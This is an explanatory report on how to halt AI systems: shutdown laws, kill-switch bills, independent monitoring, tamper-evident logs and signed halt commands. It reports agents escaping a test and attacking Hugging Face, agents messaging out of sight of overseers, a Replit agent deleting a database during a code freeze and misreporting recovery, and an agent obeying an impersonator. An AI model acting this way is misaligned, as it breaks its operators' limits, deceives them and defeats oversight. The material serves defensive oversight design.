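Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully specifies how several parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve and when operation may resume. Korea's law on intelligent information services, for example, provides for an emergency shutdown only when a government agency requests one. Counting AI instruments also gives little information about older sector rules, such as those on trading, which can bind an AI program without mentioning AI.

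Perez also studied what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents dating from 2003 onwards. He used 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. He excluded cases in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

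For each incident, the models recorded what had stopped the system: a technical cutoff, a private company's decision, a platform or cloud provider, a court, a government order, or nothing. They also classified whether a stop would have been feasible and, if a feasible stop was absent, what was missing.

In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents, nothing stopped the system. What was missing depended on the type of harm:

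| Type of harm or system | Examples | What was mostly missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, economic and societal harm | Deepfakes, fraud, biased risk scores | Legal or institutional authority to stop the system |
| Physical harm and agentic systems | Vehicles, robots | Technical capacity to stop the system |

If this pattern is right, a new legal power would help most with deepfakes and fraud. It would do little to halt a robot that lacks a working stop mechanism unless the law also required the manufacturer to build one.

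Stops were more common among more autonomous systems. Perez reads this as an early sign of the problem agents pose. It could also be because driverless cars and similar machines already have supervisors and regulators, which deepfake tools often lack. The database contained few agentic incidents, so it offers limited evidence about the systems that now worry lawmakers most.

The two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of cases, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some agreement would occur by chance, especially when one answer is very common. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

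κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system, 0.47 for whether AI was central, and only 0.32 for feasibility. The 0.46 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on what stopped the system in about 63% of cases: (0.80 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.46.

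The finding about what was missing depends on those feasibility judgments, so it is less certain than the finding that most incidents ended without a stop. Perez resolved disagreements under rules he fixed before applying them to the whole collection, and he decided the hard cases himself. But he wrote those rules after looking at disagreements in 200 incidents. Two models can also make the same mistake, which leaves no disagreement to resolve.

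The database contains only publicly reported incidents. A stop that prevents all harm may never be reported, so the true share of malfunctions without a stop is probably below 80%. A stop also would not have helped in every case that lacked one. For example, someone who has published a deepfake may have finished with the software before anyone complains.

### Proposals for a mandatory shutdown

By early December 2026, US lawmakers had proposed several bills and recommendations, but none of those in the table had become law.

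| Proposal | Who could order a shutdown | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, House of Representatives | Secretary of Homeland Security | In committee in late August 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act, Senate | The company that develops the system | Fast-track request blocked on 16 September 2026 |
| California's recommendations | The developer first, then state officials | Bills drafted by 1 December 2026 |

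The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002. According to the sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

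According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), losing control of a model is one of the incidents that would permit an order. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Kill Switch Act*, adds that later rulemaking would decide which technologies and companies the bill covers.

The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They cited the incident as a reason for acting, but the U.S. House draft is dated 13 July, so they had written a version before the disclosure.

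Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a different allocation of authority in his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but leave its use to the company. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance the bill. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, and one objection is enough to defeat such a request. The Washington Examiner's headline on Touchberry's *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026) overstates the result, because the objection closed the fast route but didn't defeat the bill.

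On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order telling state agencies to report by 16 November on whether an AI kill switch was feasible. The order did not impose one, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a prompt full shutdown.

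UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises the limited state power recommended in the agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Their order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger passed. The state's emergency office would investigate every order afterwards and update its safety guidance.

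The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, reports that the plan gives the developer the first duty to contain a fault and lets the state step in only if the danger is grave and the company can't or won't act. Developers would prepare shutdown procedures with cloud providers, covering training runs, autonomous agents and access to models. Independent specialists would periodically test the procedures, including whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

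Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass the legislation within 30 days, before he left office, as Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. On 1 December he said that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he planned another executive order the following week to prepare agencies for them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) notes that any special session would more likely fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

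### Arguments over mandated shutdown

Supporters of a public shutdown power argue that a company may be unable or unwilling to stop its own product. Stopping can cost it money while the harm falls on others. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu calls for clear federal authority as well as a technical switch. The Hugging Face attack gives his case some support because it showed that a leading developer could lose control of its own agents. But Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and Perez writes that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, officials would not have known which company to order to stop, so a shutdown power could not have helped without a way to identify the agents.

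The June directive provides a better argument for legislation. The government obtained a shutdown without a dedicated AI law, under an unpublished order with no stated legal basis. A statute could require officials to produce evidence, let a court review it and set conditions for the model's return. Anthropic, which received the order, accepted the principle of such a process. But a clear power would also be easier to use, so officials might act more often than they need to. California's evidence test and court review address that risk, although an order that takes effect immediately can do damage before a judge hears the case.

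Paul objected to the scope of the requirements, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks before Congress imposed broad requirements. Kennedy answered that another study would only cause delay. The bills partly address Paul's objection because they focus on advanced models, so a small prescription tool would probably fall outside them. But if the tool relies on one of those models, shutting down the model would also disable the tool. H.R. 9917 also leaves its coverage to later rulemaking, which makes it hard to tell in advance who would bear the cost.

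TechRepublic raises a related concern about business continuity. SB 1047 would have required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to consider, as appropriate, whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. That would have been a useful precaution, but a developer can't know the state of every customer's plant, so the waterworks would still need its float controller. Throttling or suspending a model instead could soften the effect, provided customers knew what each measure would do to their systems.

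Critics can also argue that a switch won't reach copies outside the developer's control. Al Bayan reports that California's own study acknowledges that models already on independent outside servers are difficult to disable, and calls full shutdown a last resort. This difficulty weakens the case for relying on a switch after release, but the developer or its cloud provider can still cut off the servers through which most users reach a hosted model. It is also a reason to build and test the stop before anyone distributes the model.

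President Trump's administration objects more broadly that new restrictions could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. A duty to maintain a tested shutdown takes some engineering work, but a company can still train a better model. California's report also proposes a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists alongside the shutdown power. Such a cap could slow development directly, so the competition argument is stronger against the cap than against the shutdown duty.

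## Giving the operator direct sight of the system's state

Anyone with the right to halt a system needs evidence to decide whether to halt it. A control room full of instruments may not provide that evidence, as the staff of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania found on 28 March 1979.

### The light at Three Mile Island

During the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve opened as designed to let off high pressure in the reactor's cooling system. When the pressure dropped, the valve received a signal to close but stuck open, and cooling water kept escaping. The President's Commission on the accident found that the valve's light on the control panel showed only that the signal had been sent. The operators thought it meant the valve was shut, and the leak continued for more than two hours. The plant had added the light because the valve had also stuck open about a year earlier.

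BTW Media's *Three Mile Island control room instrumentation accountability* lists other available signs of the leak: drain pipes hotter than normal, rising radiation and a filling sump in the containment building, and falling pressure in the cooling system. The escaping water caused all of these, and none depended on the signal to the valve.

The operators also misinterpreted a gauge that measured the actual water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding water to the reactor. The operators had learned in training to hold the pressurizer at a set level, and they feared that the whole system was filling up. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which left much of the core uncovered for long periods. According to the commission, full flow would have prevented the damage to the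 core even with the valve stuck open. The level in the pressurizer was a poor guide to how much water covered the fuel, and the panel had no direct indication that the cooling water was turning into steam.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* concludes that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy for a valve's position. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called for reactors to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room, according to its *Task II.D*. The regulations in the NRC's *References and Guidance* still include direct indication of valve position.

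### False readings in a cyberattack

The makers of Stuxnet, unlike anyone at Three Mile Island, meant to mislead a plant's operators. This malicious program, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses how it worked. According to a passage that Quotables (2018) reproduces, the attack code placed itself between the plant's sensors and the legitimate control program. It recorded a short stretch of normal readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack.

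The false readings reached the control-room screens, the software alarms and the control program. A second screen or another software alarm would not have helped if it took its data from the same controller. A sensor with its own wire to its own display could have shown operators that the readings were false, provided the attackers had not reached it too. Attackers have since targeted separate safety controllers.

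### Measuring the effect by a separate path

The two cases suggest that the operator's display should show the measured effect of a command, and that the measurement should arrive by a path the automation cannot write to. The light at Three Mile Island showed a command instead of its effect, and at Natanz the attack code could write to the path that supplied the screens.

Several kinds of evidence can help the operator judge whether pump five at the waterworks is filling the tank. The table lists them in order, each closer than the last to the harm the operator wants to prevent.

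| Evidence | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's log contains "start pump five" | The agent issued a command | The pump may not have started |
| The current meter shows pump five drawing power | The motor has power | The shaft may have broken, or a valve may be shut |
| The flow meter shows water in the delivery pipe | The pump is moving water | The pipe may leak before it reaches the tank |
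| The float rises | The tank is filling | The float may have stuck on the way up |

A dedicated sensor is the simplest way to follow the rule. For the relief-valve problem, one solution was a sensor that detects the sound of steam. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes tests in which engineers fitted sound sensors to six types of relief and safety valve and operated the valves under simulated plant conditions. They also measured background noise at two kinds of reactor. The sound level was 100 to 1,000 times greater with the valve open than with it shut, depending on the type of valve. That difference is large enough for even a poorly calibrated sensor to distinguish an open valve from a shut one, and the reading does not depend on the signal sent to close the valve.

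Extra sensors cost money to install and maintain. Some owners of boiling-water reactors later objected that a dedicated system for valve position was expensive and brought little benefit, because temperature sensors in the discharge pipes already showed when a valve was open. Their objection was about which independent measurement to use, and the cheaper temperature sensors also measure an effect of the valve being open.

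Separate sensors can still fail together. Suppose each of two level sensors is wrong 1% of the time. If their faults are independent, both are wrong 0.01% of the time. But if a tenth of each sensor's faults come from a shared cause, such as a failed power supply, both are wrong about 0.11% of the time (0.1% + 0.9% × 0.9%), roughly eleven times as often. Two sensors of different types on different power supplies are therefore less likely to fail together than two identical ones side by side.

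### One-way links

The agent needs to know the tank level too, but connecting it to the sensors could give it a way to alter their readings. A *one-way link* is hardware that can carry data in only one direction. A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. The detector cannot emit light, so no data can travel back, whatever software runs on either side.

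At the waterworks, a small box could read the float and the flow meters, display their values on the operator's panel and send a copy to the agent through a one-way link. The agent could use the readings but could not reach the box to change them. If the one-way link instead ran from the agent's computer to the panel, it would protect the agent from the panel, but the agent could still send false values to the panel.

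The receiver on a one-way link can't request retransmission of a lost message, so engineers have the sender number its messages and transmit at fixed intervals. Operators can then notice a gap in the numbering or a missed transmission. The panel should also show the age of each reading, because a display that froze an hour ago at 800 cubic metres looks the same as a working display for a tank holding steady at that volume.

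In *Deterministic Human Governance for Autonomous Systems*, Pearson proposes a physically isolated observer that reads "unspoofable telemetry" over a one-way link and can halt the system through its own hardware line. The published summary gives no thresholds, hardware specifications or test results. "Unspoofable" is also an overstatement, because someone could prop up a sensor's float with a piece of wood and change the reading without touching the link.

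### Logs written outside the automation

An operator who arrives halfway through a fault also needs to know what happened earlier. A log written by the agent is reported state, so a log written by the equipment that carries out the action is better. At the waterworks, the cabinet that switches the pumps could record every start and stop in a log that the agent has no password for.

Investigators at Three Mile Island got much of their information from such a record, which existed by chance. The reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, had installed a data recorder temporarily for the plant's start-up and never removed it. According to the commission, regulators did not require one as standard equipment.

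The security of an AI agent's log depends partly on where in the software the logging happens. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a hardened version of OpenClaw, a program that connects a personal AI assistant to chat services and tools. OpenClaw loads plug-ins without checking their signatures. Metere argues that a logging plug-in would be loaded the same way, so the protection has to be part of the host program and start before any plug-in runs. This keeps the log away from the plug-ins, but someone who takes over the host program could still write false entries.

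An intruder may also edit the log afterwards. A *hash-chained log* makes such edits detectable. Each entry includes a fingerprint, which a hash function calculates from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprintₙ = H(fingerprintₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

A toy version of H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number of pumps running and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 15.

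| Entry | Pumps running | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (02:00) | 2 | 7 × 15 + 2 = 107 | 07 |
| 2 (02:05) | 6 | 7 × 7 + 6 = 55 | 55 |
| 3 (02:10) | 6 | 7 × 55 + 6 = 391 | 91 |

Suppose a forger changes entry 2 from six pumps to two, to hide when the fault began. Anyone who repeats the calculation now gets 7 × 7 + 2 = 51, but the log has 55. If the forger replaces 55 with 51, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where 7 × 51 + 6 = 363 gives 63, but the log has 91. The forger can make the chain consistent again by replacing 91 with 63. But if the operator's panel has kept its own copy of the last fingerprint, 91, the operator can see that it doesn't match the forged log.

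The chain therefore offers little protection if the only copy is on a machine that the forger controls, so someone else has to hold a recent fingerprint. Checking the log against that fingerprint also shows whether anyone has removed entries from the end. The chain alone can't show this, because the first two entries form a valid chain ending in 55. Real hash functions produce much longer fingerprints, so a forger has no practical way to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

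Metere's software keeps a log of this kind. Its test suite includes 95 simulated attacks, some of which alter, shorten or reorder the log, and Metere reports that the software passed them all. Metere wrote both the software and the paper, so the result is evidence that the software resists the attacks one developer anticipated.

Even a perfect chain can't show that the entries were true when the equipment wrote them. If the float sticks at 800, the log will contain an authentic and unaltered series of wrong levels. It also can't show that the log is complete, because an event that no equipment recorded leaves no gap in the chain.

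### How pilots use raw data

Airline pilots make a similar distinction. They use *raw data* to mean indications that come directly from instruments and radio receivers, such as the needle that shows how far the aircraft has strayed from the radio beam leading to the runway. A *flight director* is a computer that displays bars showing how to steer along a chosen path. If the crew leaves it in the wrong mode, the bars can be centred while the aircraft drifts away from the beam, but the needle will show the drift.

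Flight crews compare the needles with the computer's guidance during an approach, and they practise flying by the needles alone in case the computer fails. The operator at the waterworks could likewise read the float every hour, even when the agent's page looks normal. Otherwise the first time she relies on the panel may be during an emergency.

Cockpit instruments can be wrong as well. In 2009 ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The aircraft had several probes, but the same ice affected more than one, and the crew had to work out what was happening from inconsistent airspeed readings.

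### Raw state for an AI agent

An AI agent has no physical equipment of its own to monitor, but everything it does leaves traces in other systems. The owners of those systems can record its actions there without relying on the agent's own reports.

| Raw state | Where to record it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The program that passes the model's requests to its tools | Whether the request had the intended effect |
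| Credentials used | The service that checks passwords and keys | Who acted, if several agents share a key |
| Network traffic | A firewall outside the agent's machine | The content, if the agent encrypts it |
| Files and accounts changed | The storage system or database that holds them | Changes in systems that nobody monitors |

Like the light at Three Mile Island, a record of tool calls shows only that a command was sent. If an agent sends a command to delete a file, the operator has to check the storage system to see whether the file is gone. An operator assessing damage should therefore start with the files and accounts, then use the tool calls to find out how the damage happened.

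Anything the agent writes about its own work is reported state, including the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Developers can learn a lot from that reasoning, and it can justify a halt, for example when it contains a plan to delete a database. But the model generates its reasoning in the same way as its other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation that selected the action. It may omit the factor that mattered, so reassuring reasoning is only weak evidence that the system is safe.

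Even specialists with time to study the record have trouble inferring an agent's motive from its behaviour and reasoning. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Perez quotes their cautious finding that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding how the test's scoring program worked. An operator with 20 minutes to respond needs to know which systems the agents have entered, and she can usually act without knowing why they entered them.

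A model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes while it produces text, are closer to raw state. Equipment can copy them without relying on anything the model writes. Researchers train small classifiers to recognise activation patterns that accompany deception or other unwanted behaviour. These classifiers may work on their training examples but fail on unfamiliar ones. Nobody has an equivalent of the tank's 900-cubic-metre mark, a value at which any operator can safely conclude that something is wrong. Activations can add a reason to investigate, but they aren't yet readable enough to justify a halt on their own. A company that rents a hosted model usually can't access them.

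### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) identifies him as the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. He had ordered a freeze on all code changes. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database anyway. Lemkin said it then fabricated reports and user data and told him recovery was impossible.

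LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces Lemkin's posts of 18 July. The agent had told him that Replit's *rollback*, a function that returns a project to an earlier saved version, did not work for databases and that every version of the database was gone. He tried the rollback and it worked. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

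He would have lost the data in either case if he had believed the agent. Replit's own documentation was a better source because it was independent of the agent. According to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, Replit had documented that a rollback also reverts database changes. That described what the function should do, and only trying it could show whether it worked. A rollback discards everything done since the saved version, so a careful user would first copy whatever remained.

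The operator could have checked the damage independently by counting the records directly in the database, which would have shown that thousands were missing. But if an agent then filled the database with invented users, the count could return to normal. A more reliable check is to compare the contents with a backup that the agent cannot write to, for example by looking up 20 known customers.

When Lemkin pressed the agent, it admitted that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Reports repeated the word "panicked", but it is no better evidence of what happened inside the model than the agent's claim about the rollback was. An operator could, however, check the admission about the commands against the database's own records.

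Most details of the incident come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. According to Fortune, the company's new safeguards included automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures limit what an agent can destroy and make recovery easier, but none gives the user an independent view of what the agent has done.

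Vanlightly's *Remediation* discusses a second incident a few days later, in which Google's coding agent Gemini CLI deleted the files of a user who was experimenting with it.

### A cross-check at the waterworks

An operator can often detect a false report by comparing it with a measurement of a related quantity. Suppose all six pumps are running, but the tank level on the agent's page is stuck at 800 cubic metres. The utility has a flow meter on the pipe into the tank and another on the pipe to the town, both wired directly to the operator's panel. Over five minutes, the meters record 75 cubic metres flowing in and 25 flowing out, so the tank should have gained 50, but the agent's page still shows 800.

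Measurement error could explain a small difference. If the instruments can be wrong by at most 10 cubic metres between them over five minutes, the panel should raise an alarm when

|(inflow − outflow) × time − reported change| > 10

Here the left side is |(900 − 300) × 1/12 − 0| = 50. Error accounts for at most 10 of that, so at least 40 cubic metres remain unexplained.

The agent's page may be wrong, but it could also be right. If the pipe has burst between the flow meter and the tank, the water is going into the ground and the level really is steady. A float reading of 850 means that the page is wrong, while 800 suggests a leak or a faulty flow meter. Six pumps should not be running in either case, so the operator can hand them to the float controller before looking for the cause. The controller needs its own float, however, because a single stuck float could give both her and the controller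 a false reading.

With a 5-minute check, the operator would get her warning in 5 minutes instead of the 8 or 15 assumed earlier. The remaining steps still take 7 minutes, so the pumps would stop 12 minutes after the fault begins, with 8 minutes to spare.

Real measurement errors rarely have a sharp upper limit, so any alarm threshold is a compromise. Suppose instead that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cubic metres, so about two thirds of them are smaller than 10. The panel makes the comparison every five minutes, or 288 times a day. The last column assumes that the fault starts at the beginning of an interval.

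| Alarm when the difference exceeds | False alarms | Chance of catching the six-pump fault at the first check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cubic metres | About 91 a day | Over 99.9% |
| 30 cubic metres | About 5 a week | About 98% |
| 40 cubic metres | About one every 55 days | About 84% |

With the threshold at 40, a second check five minutes later raises the chance of detection to about 97%, if the errors in the two checks are independent. That might be acceptable with 20 minutes available. If the tank started at 950, it would overflow just as the first check took place, so the utility would need to check more often or rely on the automatic trip.

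### Too much data

An operator who received ninety-one false alarms a day would quickly learn to ignore the panel. The broader objection to giving people raw data is that they can't absorb it. Software summarises a plant's condition because nobody can watch every sensor, and removing it could leave the operator worse informed.

Three Mile Island supports the objection. The commission found that more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Several instruments went off scale, and the printer that listed the alarms fell far behind events and jammed at one point. The firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. An operator had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility took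 no corrective action.

AI agents can produce far more messages than an operator can easily read. Perez reports that in the July 2026 incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had set up themselves. At ten seconds per message, a person would need more than eight days without sleep to read them all.

After the Three Mile Island accident, regulators asked for a small display alongside the detailed instruments. NRC's *Task I.D* records the requirement for this console, which the NRC said was meant to display a minimum set of variables critical to safety. The operator checks these values first and turns to the detailed instruments when one is abnormal.

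The panel at the waterworks could follow the same pattern. It might show the float level, the number of pumps drawing power, the net flow into the tank and the result of the cross-check, and how old each value is. Selecting a value would open its history and the readings behind it. Since the four values come from separate sensors, the display stays short without relying on the agent to summarise the plant.

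The 70,000 messages could also have been tracked as a single number. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so the expected number of messages between them was zero. If a network counter had shown any number above zero, an operator would have had enough reason to investigate without first reading a message. The counter would have worked only if someone had thought to monitor the route the agents used.

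The main weakness of a short display is that its designers have to predict which measurements will matter, and an operator who sees four normal values may not look for others. Independent reviewers can find some of the gaps before an accident happens. When NRC staff reviewed one plant's safety display, they judged the selection of measurements generally adequate for a wide range of events, but asked for a direct indication of whether the containment building was sealed off.

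## Signing a halt command and checking it

The operator's halt command travels from the control room to the cabinet, often over a radio link or shared network that other people can access. The receivers on Polish trains, on American freight trains and in an experimental AI agent either had no reliable way to distinguish genuine commands from false ones or did not always use the method they had.

### False stop signals on Polish railways

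Polish railways use a system called radio-stop, in which a radio signal brings trains in the area to an emergency halt. Strzelecki (2023), in *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network*, reported that someone had sent the signal without authorization overnight, stopping trains in the north-west of the country. The track operator, PKP PLK, counted delays on more than 20 connections that night, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that by the end of that August weekend, false signals had stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions. The following Tuesday, false signals stopped another 25 trains, delaying them by an average of seven minutes. Prosecutors charged two men, one of them a police officer,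 according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

A government spokesman at first pointed to Russian attempts to destabilize Poland. But the signal was unsigned, so nothing in it showed whether it came from a foreign saboteur or a local troublemaker.

PKP PLK said that the false signals had not endangered passengers, since radio-stop isn't connected to the equipment that controls traffic. Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) took a later case more seriously. Its *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* describes the arrest of a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year, starting in March 2024. The agency accuses him of risking a large-scale disaster. The two assessments concern different places, and stopping a train on a bridge can be much more dangerous than stopping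 one on open track.

Authentication is expensive to add later, because every train and signal box needs new equipment. In Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*, PKP PLK's president estimated that replacing the radios would cost about 200 million złoty, mostly to the train companies. In January 2025 Poland's infrastructure ministry told parliament that digital radio should eliminate unauthorized stops, but that it could not give a completion date (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The project covered about 13,800 kilometres of line. In February 2026, PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) announced that digital radio would soon be working on about 1,500 kilometres.

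### Brake commands on American freight trains

An end-of-train device rides on the last wagon of a freight train and sends status data by radio to a unit in the locomotive. It can also receive a command to apply the brakes at the rear, according to SecurityWeek. In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that this link authenticates commands too weakly (CVE-2025-1727). CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) says an attacker could stop a train suddenly or induce brake failure. The flaw affects every version of the protocol. CISA knew of no attacks using it, and an attacker could not exploit it remotely. The American railways' trade association is working on replacement equipment.

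A false radio-stop signal can only stop trains, so leaving that channel open risks some delay but keeps the stop easy to use. If a channel also carries commands that can weaken the brakes, an outsider who gets into it may be able to prevent a stop as well as cause one.

### An AI agent and its owner's name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent called Ash, which took instructions on the chat service Discord, obeyed a stranger. A researcher who was not Ash's owner changed their display name to the owner's, "Chris", and made privileged requests. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash checked the permanent account number behind the name, saw that it didn't match the owner's and refused.

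The researcher then opened a new private channel. Ash had no record there of the earlier exchange, judged the researcher's identity by name and tone, and accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and configuration and reassigned administrative access. The paper is less clear about the shutdown. Its summary reports that Ash complied, but the caption to the relevant screenshot says only that Ash began preparing to shut down.

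Ash had a check that worked, but nothing made the model apply it every time. A small receiver program outside the model applies the same check to every message. Putting the owner's account number in Ash's standing instructions would help on Discord, but Shapira and colleagues point out that agents also work in places without stable account numbers. They conclude that any system relying on a presented identity stays vulnerable unless it uses cryptography or several independent proofs of identity.

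### What the message contains

A useful halt command has to specify what it applies to and for how long. If the operator signs only the word "stop", an attacker could replay the message next year, or send it to any other cabinet that holds her public key.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Pump cabinet 3 |
| Action | Hand control to the float controller |
| Scope | Pumps 1 to 6 |
| Key identifier | Operator B |
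| Counter | 418 |
| Issued | 02:09:00 |
| Expires | 02:11:00 |
| Signature | 64 bytes, calculated over all the fields above |

The signature protects only the fields used to compute it. If the scope were left out, an attacker could change "pumps 1 to 6" to "pump 6" in transit, leaving five pumps running, and the signature would still be valid.

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a way for people to rule on cases that an AI agent may not decide alone. The person's signature covers the case number, the person's identity, the decision and the time, but not the action under discussion. The signature alone can therefore prove that someone approved case 57, but not what action that case involved. A later version of the proposal requires anyone relying on the approval to also check the supervising software's signature on the request that describes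 the action.

### The receiver's checks, in order

The receiver in the cabinet works through the message before it touches the switches.

| Step | Check | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The length and format are right | A malformed message crashes the receiver |
| 2 | The key identifier is on the cabinet's list | A former employee's key still works |
| 3 | The signature matches the message and the key | Someone forges an order or alters a genuine one |
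| 4 | The target is this cabinet | A genuine order for another plant takes effect here |
| 5 | This key may order this action on these pumps | Someone entitled only to halt the pumps restarts them |
| 6 | The time lies between issue and expiry | An attacker delays an order and releases it days later |
| 7 | The counter is higher than the last one accepted from this key | An attacker replays an old order |

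The receiver checks the signature early because it can't trust anything else in the message until that check succeeds. Before then, it uses the key identifier only to look up which public key to try. It must not store the new counter until all seven checks have succeeded. Otherwise a forger could send an invalid message with the counter 999,999, and the cabinet would then reject the operator's genuine number 419 as old.

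The receiver can lose power between acting on a command and storing its counter, so the order of these two steps should depend on the command. For a halt, the receiver should act first. If the power then fails, the worst outcome is that somebody replays the halt once and stops pumps that may not need stopping. For a resume command, the receiver should store the counter first, so that a power cut can lose the command but nobody can replay it.

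Kairos' *HITL Override Protocol*, the documentation of a commercial product, describes a similar sequence for a command to proceed. When automatic checks have blocked an agent's action, an operator can sign a token that lets that one action through. The software looks up the key, verifies the signature, and checks the expiry time with 30 seconds' tolerance. It also compares a hash of the blocked request with the one in the token, so that a token for one action can't release another. After twelve such local checks, it can ask a central server to mark the token as used. If a check fails, or the server doesn't respond within five seconds, the action stays blocked.

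That rule is safe because the token gives permission, but it would be unsafe in a halt receiver, where any failed check or unreachable server would leave the pumps running. A halt receiver should minimize the checks that a genuine order could fail, and it should not depend on a distant server.

### Counters, clocks and challenges

Each of the three usual defences against replay requires something different of the equipment.

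A *counter* is the simplest way to reject replayed commands. If the cabinet has accepted number 418, it rejects 418 and everything below. It accepts any higher number, so a lost message doesn't block the next one. The cabinet has to remember the number through a power cut, and each operator's key needs its own counter, or two people sending at the same time could block each other. A counter doesn't stop an attacker who intercepts number 419 before it arrives and releases it a week later, because the cabinet will still accept 419 if it hasn't accepted a higher number since.

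With a *clock*, the cabinet rejects the delayed message because the order has expired. But a genuine halt can now fail if the clock is wrong. If the cabinet's clock gains one second a day and nobody corrects it, after 120 days it will be two minutes fast and will reject each of the operator's two-minute orders on arrival. An attacker who can change the clock can cause the same failure within hours. An order can also be replayed until it expires, so the sample message has both a counter and an expiry time.

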